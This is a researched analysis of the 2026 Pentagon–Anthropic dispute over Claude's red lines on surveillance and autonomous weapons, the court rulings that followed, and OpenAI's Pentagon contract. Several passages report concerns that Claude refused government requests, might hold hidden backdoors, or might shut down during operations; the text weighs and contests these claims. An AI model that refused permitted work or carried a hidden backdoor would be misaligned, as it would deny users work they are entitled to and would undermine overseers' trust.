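In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supports several military uses of AI and says he believes in the "existential importance" of using it to defend democracies. He supports lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, as well as the planning and cyber work that Claude was already doing. He calls partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He adds that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked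 to the Chinese Communist Party.

He objects to mass domestic surveillance because it is "incompatible with democratic values". He argues that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently officials would have needed many analysts to combine them. A powerful model can automatically assemble the records into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population. A contract that permits all lawful uses would therefore permit this surveillance.

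Better technology would not remove this objection, because a more accurate model would produce a more accurate picture of each citizen and make the danger worse. In his emails, Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his public argument does not depend on this technical concern.

A change in the law could matter more. In an interview on 28 February, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Amodei called on Congress to set limits. If Congress banned the bulk purchase of Americans' data, the Pentagon's term and Anthropic's red line would rule out much the same thing. Amodei does not say what Anthropic would do if Congress debated the practice and approved it. He could still argue that the choice was undemocratic, but not that lawmakers had failed to keep up.

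His objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly practical. He writes that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. A mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He also argues that these weapons cannot exercise the judgment of professional soldiers and need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but he says the Pentagon did not accept.

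This limit is therefore meant to be temporary. If models became reliable enough and the guardrails existed, Amodei's stated reasons would no longer prevent Anthropic from supplying Claude for such weapons. David Mathers, a commenter on Jacob_Peacock's forum post *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), pointed this out a day after the designation. He admired the stand on surveillance as principled, but warned that Anthropic was not "objecting to killbots as a matter of principle".

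Amodei does not specify how reliable a model would have to be, or who would decide when it was ready. Anthropic has some claim to expertise here, and in a January email Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But the Pentagon also tests each Claude model before using it, and Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of any autonomous weapon. An official could reasonably reply that an unreliable model would fail those tests. Anthropic's limit would then matter mainly if officials waived the review or lowered the standard, and the directive leaves room for both.

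Amodei describes fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". This leaves it unclear whether he would count a weapon that picks its own targets under an operator's supervision as fully autonomous or as one of the partially autonomous weapons he supports. The directive treats such a weapon as autonomous. Senator Chris Coons defended Anthropic's limits as "commonsense policies" in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), and took the weapons limit to cover operations "without a human-enabled off switch". On that reading, adding an off switch would satisfy the limit.

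Amodei also calls the government's two legal threats "inherently contradictory", since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other treats Claude as essential. He is only partly right, because a military can depend on a product and still distrust its maker. But the remedies do conflict, since Hegseth could not protect the military from Anthropic's software by forcing Anthropic to supply more of it.

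Finally, Amodei accepts that the Pentagon may choose another supplier and promises to help it switch without disrupting operations. This weakens the charge that he was trying to control the military, since he was only refusing to sell Claude for two purposes. In February 2026, however, no other company's model was yet in use on the Pentagon's classified systems.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument was that accountable officials, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. Michael said that "you can't have an AI company sell AI to the Department of War" and then stop the department from doing "Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026). Pentagon officials also claimed authority over technical questions. According to Lin's summary of their position in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department must decide which functions its AI tools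 can safely perform.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the government in court. Its argument, given in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, is that a vendor who can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no harm. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to prefer a supplier with fewer conditions, but it does not show that Anthropic's conditions were illegitimate, because accountable officials had agreed to them in July 2025.

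The officials also thought Anthropic's limits were impractical. They told Axios that there are many grey areas in what counts as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon, and that the military cannot argue each case with a private company. Michael later gave the court an example, declaring that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that the company wanted any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is accurate, though, Anthropic made its position harder to defend by offering exceptions. An absolute ban would have restricted the Pentagon more, but it would not have required officers to call a company during an operation.

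The Pentagon denied wanting either of the forbidden uses, but according to the Internet Governance Project, it refused to include a contractual ban on the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. Its last offer reportedly would have allowed the analysis of purchased data. These positions are compatible if officials do not consider the analysis of legally bought data to be mass surveillance. Anthropic does, so the denial could not have reassured the company much.

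Officials also complained that Anthropic's restrictions had already interfered with the government's work, but the evidence for this is weak. In court they repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the district court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

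Michael also wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations, apparently a reference to the inquiry about the Maduro raid. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to it. Neither incident involved a red line or shows that Anthropic interrupted a military operation. The company maintains that its two exceptions had not affected "a single government mission".

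In his memorandum, Michael also warned that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it in the middle of a war. The government's lawyers later backed away from the claim that the company could interfere with a deployed model. On a podcast quoted by Semafor, Michael said Boeing was welcome to use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighter jets, because he did not trust what a model with Anthropic's "policy bias" might produce.

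This argument has some merit, because Anthropic does train Claude to follow particular values, and nobody can fully inspect a model to see how those values affect its work. The Internet Governance Project, which called the designation excessively punitive, still thought the Pentagon had a legitimate concern that a built-in refusal might block something it needed to do. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its lawyers then relied on a loss of trust in Anthropic, which they attributed partly to the company's conduct in the press.

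### Criticisms of the red lines

Unlike the Pentagon, some critics thought Anthropic had prohibited too little. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, raised the issue of targeting in Scientific American. The Israeli military has reportedly used AI systems called Lavender and Gospel to generate long lists of targets, which a human operator approves before each strike. Asaro objected that this effectively automates target selection, even though it falls outside a strict definition of an autonomous weapon. Claude could do similar work inside Palantir's software without crossing Anthropic's red line.

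The human who approves such a list may be a weak safeguard. The Internet Governance Project warned of automation bias, the tendency of operators to defer to a machine and gradually stop exercising their own judgment. An operator who has seen a model make many good suggestions may not check the next one carefully. Anthropic's weapons limit requires a human to make the decision, but does not require that they have enough time or information to make it well.

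In June 2026, Amodei confirmed how narrow the limit is. Bloomberg asked him about Claude's reported role in US targeting systems during the war with Iran, and about a strike on a school in Minab. Amnesty International had described the strike as an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that if it had, the use would not have violated the company's red lines.

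Amodei's answer was consistent with what he had written in February. He had objected to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but not to a model that helps people choose targets, and he had said that military decisions belong to the military. But his reliability argument seems to apply to targeting as well. If Claude makes too many mistakes to control a weapon, it may also make mistakes when it proposes a target, and civilians' safety then depends on whether a person notices. Amodei can reply that the person has a chance to notice, but that chance depends on the pace of the operation, which Anthropic does not control.

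His uncertainty about Minab also shows that Anthropic could not have known whether the Pentagon was respecting the two red lines, because it could not see what the Pentagon was asking Claude to do. Without some right to audit the Pentagon's use, it would have had to learn of a breach from the press or an official.

The surveillance limit drew criticism too. Rosen pointed out that Anthropic did not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners, which has worried US allies since Edward Snowden's disclosures about American intelligence agencies. Anthropic has described mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and it is hard to see why only Americans would have such rights. Amodei's argument from democratic values fits the limit better, because a government that watches its own citizens can use what it learns against voters, journalists and political opponents, and so escape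 their control. Foreigners do not vote in American elections, so this argument applies less to them, though they have other reasons to object to American surveillance.

Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University doubted that anyone could state the limit simply, telling Scientific American that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to interpret what illegal surveillance of Americans means. Asaro argued that, by a simple definition, any mass data collection an AI examines is mass surveillance. These views partly support the Pentagon's complaint about grey areas, but Asaro suspected that officials might be calling the matter grey because they wanted these uses and did not want to admit it.

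Others asked why a company with these worries had sought military customers. The Internet Governance Project saw a paradox in Anthropic's approach to safety, since a model that is reliable, careful with ambiguous material and able to run on a closed network is also what an intelligence agency needs. Anthropic's answer is that democracies should have such tools. Amodei never presented the company as neutral between the United States and its adversaries, so the charge of hypocrisy mostly fails. He can still be criticised for poor judgment, because Anthropic let the military build Claude into its work while relying on contract terms it could not enforce, and officials demanded new terms within months.

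Rosen concluded that contracts are no substitute for law. A company can protect the public from its own product only until the customer finds another supplier, and neither Congress nor the public has a say in the terms of a private negotiation. Amodei's appeal to Congress suggests that he broadly agrees. He was defending a contractual limit because no adequate statute existed.

### Removing Claude from military systems

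On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. One official had told Axios that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass". The military kept using Claude after Trump's ban. According to the Internet Governance Project, the military deployed it in the attack on Iran on 28 February, less than a day after the ban.

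Other parts of the government were drawing closer to Anthropic. In April the company gave government partners access to Mythos, a new model it was deploying for cyber defence, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. News reports cited by the district court indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos. In early September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

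The 180 days ran out at the beginning of September with the work unfinished. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and would finish by the end of the month. It had switched Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's main software for analysing intelligence and finding targets, months earlier. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports Michael's claim that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, so he had good reason to praise Claude's replacements.

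He also said that the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute. That reliance had given Anthropic some bargaining power in February. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can replace any company that refuses a use, so one company's refusal will do less to prevent it.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a second designation. In early October the Pentagon confirmed to the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, relays the BBC's report. Several sources told the BBC that the military had kept using Claude until the start of October, including for operations against Iran.

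## The court rulings on punishing Anthropic for its position

Anthropic challenged its punishment in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Judge Lin in San Francisco ruled in August 2026 that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled in September that the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Claude because Anthropic had refused a contract term. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider.

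### Why there were two cases

In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress passed the older one, now known as Section 3252, because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left the military open to attack. Section 3252 lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or to command forces. The other law, Section 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers information technology more broadly.

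Congress defined the risk differently in Sections 3252 and 4713. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. It is hard to describe an American company that openly refuses a contract term as an adversary, though it easily counts as a person under Section 4713.

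Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. Congress gave the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under Section 4713. Anthropic could contest the Section 3252 designation before Lin, along with Trump's ban on federal use of Claude and Hegseth's order to military contractors, but even a complete victory there would leave the Section 4713 designation in force. A week after Lin's final ruling, Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). He could say this without defying Lin because her ruling did not cover the Section 4713 designation.

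### Lin's rulings in San Francisco

Anthropic sued on 9 March. More than a hundred alarmed business customers had contacted it, and one partner had replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The company estimated that if the measures stayed in place, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026.

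On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from enforcing any of the three measures while the case continued. *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces her examples of how far the measures reached. Trump's ban would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Under Hegseth's order, a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not be a defence contractor. Neither use has any obvious connection to the safety of military systems. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

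Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August without a trial because the main facts were undisputed. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The government's lawyers argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation could not be protected. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which is a matter of public concern even when a company raises it while bargaining. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others.

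Lin relied largely on the officials' own words as evidence of their motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in the post that announced its punishment. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures anyway. Its lawyers argued that if Anthropic had refused the term without any public statement, the Pentagon "still would have assessed the same risk". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument, partly because the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years. No evidence showed officials discussing a supply chain risk before the dispute reached the press.

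The government's lawyers also feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its moral views, whatever its contract allowed. Lin reasoned that signing would not have removed this risk, so Anthropic's refusal to sign did not explain the punishment.

The government answered that officials who wanted to punish speech would not have kept negotiating afterwards. Lin reasoned instead that if officials were still willing to make a deal in private, they were punishing the company for having gone public.

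The timing supports Lin's view less clearly than the officials' words do. Amodei rejected the contract term and published his statement on the same day, so the punishment could have been a response to either. Hegseth had also threatened the designation two days earlier and tied it to the contract term. Lin answers that even this threat came after weeks of press coverage. The evidence is mixed, but the government had the burden of proof at that stage.

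Courts allow the government more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin also held that the measures went well beyond a customer's decisions. A dissatisfied customer can stop buying, but it cannot order other companies to stop dealing with the supplier. She concluded that officials wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic, and such an example works by deterring other companies.

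Anthropic also won on other grounds. Lin found that the government had denied it due process by punishing it without first giving it a chance to reply. In a reply, the company could have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Lin also found that the company did not meet the definition in Section 3252, and that the law gave Hegseth no authority over contractors' unrelated business.

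She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude. Both her injunction and her final ruling left it free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington case went badly for Anthropic from the start. On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the second designation while they considered it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at a hearing in May, Katsas and Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, and suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the Pentagon's lack of trust in Anthropic might justify the designation. Trump had appointed both of them, while Joe Biden had appointed Lin.

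The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas based the finding of risk on how Anthropic builds Claude. The company trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a continuing operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision.

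On this reasoning, Anthropic's refusal would be a supply problem even if nobody outside the Pentagon had heard of it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. The majority held that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", as quoted in Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Under that holding, those officials would also weigh the risk, which Anthropic could raise, that a model without limits might cause a disaster.

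The majority rejected the free speech claim on similar grounds. It found that the Pentagon had acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term" that officials considered essential, not because of the company's support for more AI regulation. It also found that officials had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgently at stake.

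The majority's account of the risk is incomplete. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two red lines, so its refusal to drop them could not by itself make Claude shut down during an operation. Amodei had also told officials that he did not object to the overseas operation.

The argument is better when applied to future models, because a company that insists on a limit in its contract might also train its next model to respect that limit, and the Pentagon might not notice. At a July hearing in San Francisco, government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that officials could not evaluate them like hardware, according to the Associated Press' *Judge* (2026). The worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to the suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's term.

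Henderson disagreed with her colleagues about the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026), *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority's reading is open to challenge. Congress listed sabotage, malicious functions and the extraction of data before "otherwise manipulate", and these are mostly things a hostile person would do in secret. In that context, "manipulate" does not naturally describe a supplier that tells its customer in advance which uses it will not allow. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicate which threats it had in mind. The majority's reading does have some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in this law after writing "an adversary" in the older one.

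### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the petition's four arguments. The first is that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, since he need not show any hostility or bad motive on their part. The second is that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and justified this in "a single conclusory sentence", and that the majority was wrong to excuse the error as harmless.

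Anthropic also argues that it received less due process than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. Finally, it objects that the majority found no sign of retaliation even though Hegseth had publicly attacked the company's "ideology" and Lin had found direct evidence of retaliation in the parallel case.

A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reports that they considered the Pentagon's reason "pretextual" because officials announced the penalty on social media before producing any formal justification. The former officials also complained that the Pentagon had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass domestic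 surveillance.

Former officials warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". The D.C. Circuit's ruling applies nationwide because only that court can review these designations. The Supreme Court is the only other court that could revisit the ruling, and it agrees to hear very few cases. The former officials overstated this slightly when they wrote that no other court can revisit it.

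The technology trade association CCIA argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If many stop, the surviving designation will have some of the effect of the boycott that Lin struck down.

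The full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but three cases are weak evidence that it will do so here.

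### What a company's lawyer would conclude

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because Lin also ruled on a government-wide ban and a boycott. A judge could consistently believe that the Pentagon may exclude a supplier for refusing a contract term, but that the president may not blacklist the supplier everywhere for criticising him. But the courts disagree about the two designations, which Hegseth made at about the same time and for much the same reasons. Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic for its publicity, while the D.C. Circuit found that they were responding to its refusal.

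A lawyer relying only on Lin's ruling would see little risk in a public statement. The lawyer would say that the company may explain its red lines to the press, even during a negotiation, but should stay courteous in private and offer to help the customer switch suppliers. Amodei did both, and Lin counted them in Anthropic's favour. Speaking out even gives the company an additional legal claim, because the government can't retaliate against public criticism if the company refuses in silence.

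But that claim depends on proof of motive, and Hegseth and Trump provided an unusual amount of it. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, treats the case as an example of the trouble officials cause when they denounce businesses on social media. More careful officials could impose the same penalty in neutral language, and the next company would struggle to prove their motive and could still lose the contract even if it succeeded.

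The D.C. Circuit's ruling leads to different advice. Under it, a company gains no legal protection by keeping quiet, because a private refusal creates the same supply problem as a public one. Speaking out doesn't protect the company either if officials can point to a term it refused.

The lawyer would also want to review what the company says about its models. When Katsas explained how Anthropic restricts Claude, he quoted Amodei's description of training that gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". A company may offer such a description to reassure people that its model is safe, but the government can cite it as a reason to doubt that the model will follow orders.

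The distinction between refusing and criticising is hard to apply to a company with a red line, because the company publicly announces that it will refuse certain uses and then refuses them. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the First Amendment may protect the announcement, but the Pentagon can exclude the company for acting on it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This suggests that a company should settle its limits before it takes military work. Anthropic did that in July 2025, and officials reopened the terms within months. While the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company that will not give up its limits to avoid military work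 altogether.

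## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to a Pentagon contract with published limits

OpenAI banned military use of its models until January 2024. On 27 February 2026, hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. It accepted the term "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused, but also published three red lines and some of the contract's wording. That wording is much less restrictive than the red lines, so OpenAI's limits depend heavily on its technical restrictions.

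### How OpenAI dropped its ban

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activities with a "high risk of physical harm", and its examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed that the company had removed the words "military and warfare" without announcing it. The new policy prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

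The change mattered because much military work involves no weapon. On a plain reading, the old policy barred a logistics officer from using ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries to a combat unit, which the new one probably allowed. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that OpenAI had left itself room to support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons. She thought it would be disingenuous to claim that such work was unrelated to weapons, since armed forces use weapons through command systems.

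OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer and more readable policy, but its spokesperson would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. The company then cited its existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. In a statement quoted by the business news site Verdict, it said "it was not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the old policy.

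So OpenAI changed the rule after starting work that the rule may have prohibited. Few opponents of military AI would object to securing open-source software, and OpenAI could have made an exception for cybersecurity while keeping the rest of the ban. It is also unclear how much the ban had restrained OpenAI, which declined in 2023 to say whether it would enforce the ban. Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, was reselling OpenAI's software.

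More defence work followed in December 2024, when OpenAI agreed to help Anduril, a weapons maker, improve defences against drones. In 2025 it launched ChatGPT Gov, a version of ChatGPT for federal agencies, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as the start of OpenAI's push into the federal government. That July it won one of the Pentagon's four AI awards. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), wanted the four companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision.

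OpenAI also had a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. This was the company's largest publicly recorded payment from the federal government, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*.

### The agreement of 27 February 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly backed Anthropic's stand hours before announcing his own agreement with the Pentagon (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). In a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's most important safety principles included "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force". The Pentagon agreed with these principles, he added, and "we put them into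 our agreement".

OpenAI gave two reasons for signing. It argued that the US military needs strong AI because potential adversaries are adopting the technology, and it said it wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms and told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk.

Many people saw the timing differently. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300% in the following days and that Claude temporarily became the most popular app in the United States. Altman conceded in a memo to staff, quoted by Fortune (2026), that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, resigned on 7 March,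 writing that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

By signing that evening, OpenAI assured the Pentagon of a replacement for Claude and weakened Anthropic's bargaining position, though Altman may have sincerely wanted to calm the dispute.

### What the contract wording allows

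In the summary of its red lines, OpenAI prohibits the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. Each of the matching contract clauses has an exception that the summary leaves out.

The published wording begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", provided the use is consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". It doesn't identify these protocols, and an operational requirement could just as easily be a reason to use the model as a reason not to.

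The next clause, on weapons, bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". No US law prohibits autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) reminded Hegseth in a letter. Astral Codex Ten's guide to the dispute, *All Lawful Use*, found that only Pentagon policy regulates them specifically. The clause therefore depends mainly on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which lets the military field weapons that choose their own targets, usually with senior officials' approval.

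A lawyer could interpret "human control" strictly, as a human decision on each attack. The directive doesn't require that, so the clause would not apply to an autonomous weapon that officials had approved. More loosely, the phrase could mean whatever human role the directive requires, in which case the clause forbids only what the directive already forbids. On either interpretation, the Pentagon could have OpenAI's model direct an approved autonomous weapon without breaching this clause. The clause still has some value on the looser interpretation, because a violation of Pentagon policy would also breach the contract, which OpenAI says it could then terminate.

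The word "independently" leaves another gap, which Anthropic's red line also has. If a model proposes targets and an officer approves each one, the model is not directing the weapon independently, however little time the officer spends on each.

The contract also requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of any AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and cites the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023. The testing requirement would probably be unnecessary if the contract kept OpenAI's models out of autonomous weapons altogether.

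The date matters because OpenAI claims that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen its limits. But the date applies to the testing requirement, while the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", with no date. This fits Howard and Versweyveld's conclusion that the contract does not freeze the rules on autonomous weapons. The missing date could soon have practical effects, because Trump ordered Hegseth in June to update the directive.

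The clause on high-stakes decisions similarly bars the system only from making decisions that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing law or policy. Suppose the Pentagon wanted a model to score its employees for loyalty and automatically suspend the lowest-scoring ones. OpenAI's red line would seem to rule this out, but the contract clause would do so only if an existing rule required a human to approve each suspension.

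The original wording forbade "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", where "these authorities" were listed laws, an executive order and Pentagon directives. The digital rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides, and compared such terms to what lawyers call "weasel words". Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, considered the language "designed to allow optionality for leadership". A separate clause barred the use of the system in domestic law enforcement, except where the law permits the military to take part.

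Citing these exceptions, critics mainly argue that OpenAI mostly got the Pentagon to promise to obey existing rules. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that the law doesn't rule out the practice that worried Amodei, using AI to analyze data bought from brokers. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, wrote that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had a legal memo to justify it.

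OpenAI replied that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. This is reassuring only if both sides mean the same thing by surveillance. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, seems to have misunderstood the law. Asked whether the Pentagon could gather or analyse commercially available data at scale, she answered that it had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a declassified 2022 intelligence report on the collection of such data by the government, including the Pentagon, and a 2021 disclosure that the Defense Intelligence Agency had bought access to Americans' location data without a warrant.

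### The surveillance amendment of 2 March

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to the contract. The new text, reproduced in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), prohibits the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also agreed that this prohibition covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

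The amendment is an improvement because it appears to go further than existing law. The Pentagon can legally buy Americans' data, but it has now promised not to use that data to deliberately track them with OpenAI's system. It had reportedly refused Anthropic a similar limit a few days earlier. Perhaps officials were more willing to compromise with a company that had accepted "all lawful purposes" and was not publicly criticising them. They may also have thought the new wording left them enough freedom.

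Some evidence supports the second explanation. American agencies use the term "incidental collection" for information about Americans that they gather while looking for somebody else. If an analyst asked the model to search purchased phone records for a foreign spy's contacts in a US city, the model might need to examine the movements of a million residents, yet the Pentagon could maintain that it was deliberately tracking only the spy. Tech Policy Press says the amendment leaves unresolved how the words "deliberate" and "intentional" affect this kind of collection. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the reference to intent was a "get out of jail free card".

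Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it "surveillance" to compile dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson is not a neutral critic, because he co-founded a political action committee that Anthropic partly funds, but the published text does not define "surveillance".

OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a further agreement. If this holds, it answers one of Nolan's concerns, that the Defense Intelligence Agency might use OpenAI's models for work the law classes as military rather than intelligence. But the two added sentences do not mention intelligence agencies. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, argued that a real exclusion would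 be in the contract, and that OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract. Mulligan declined to release it, telling one critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."
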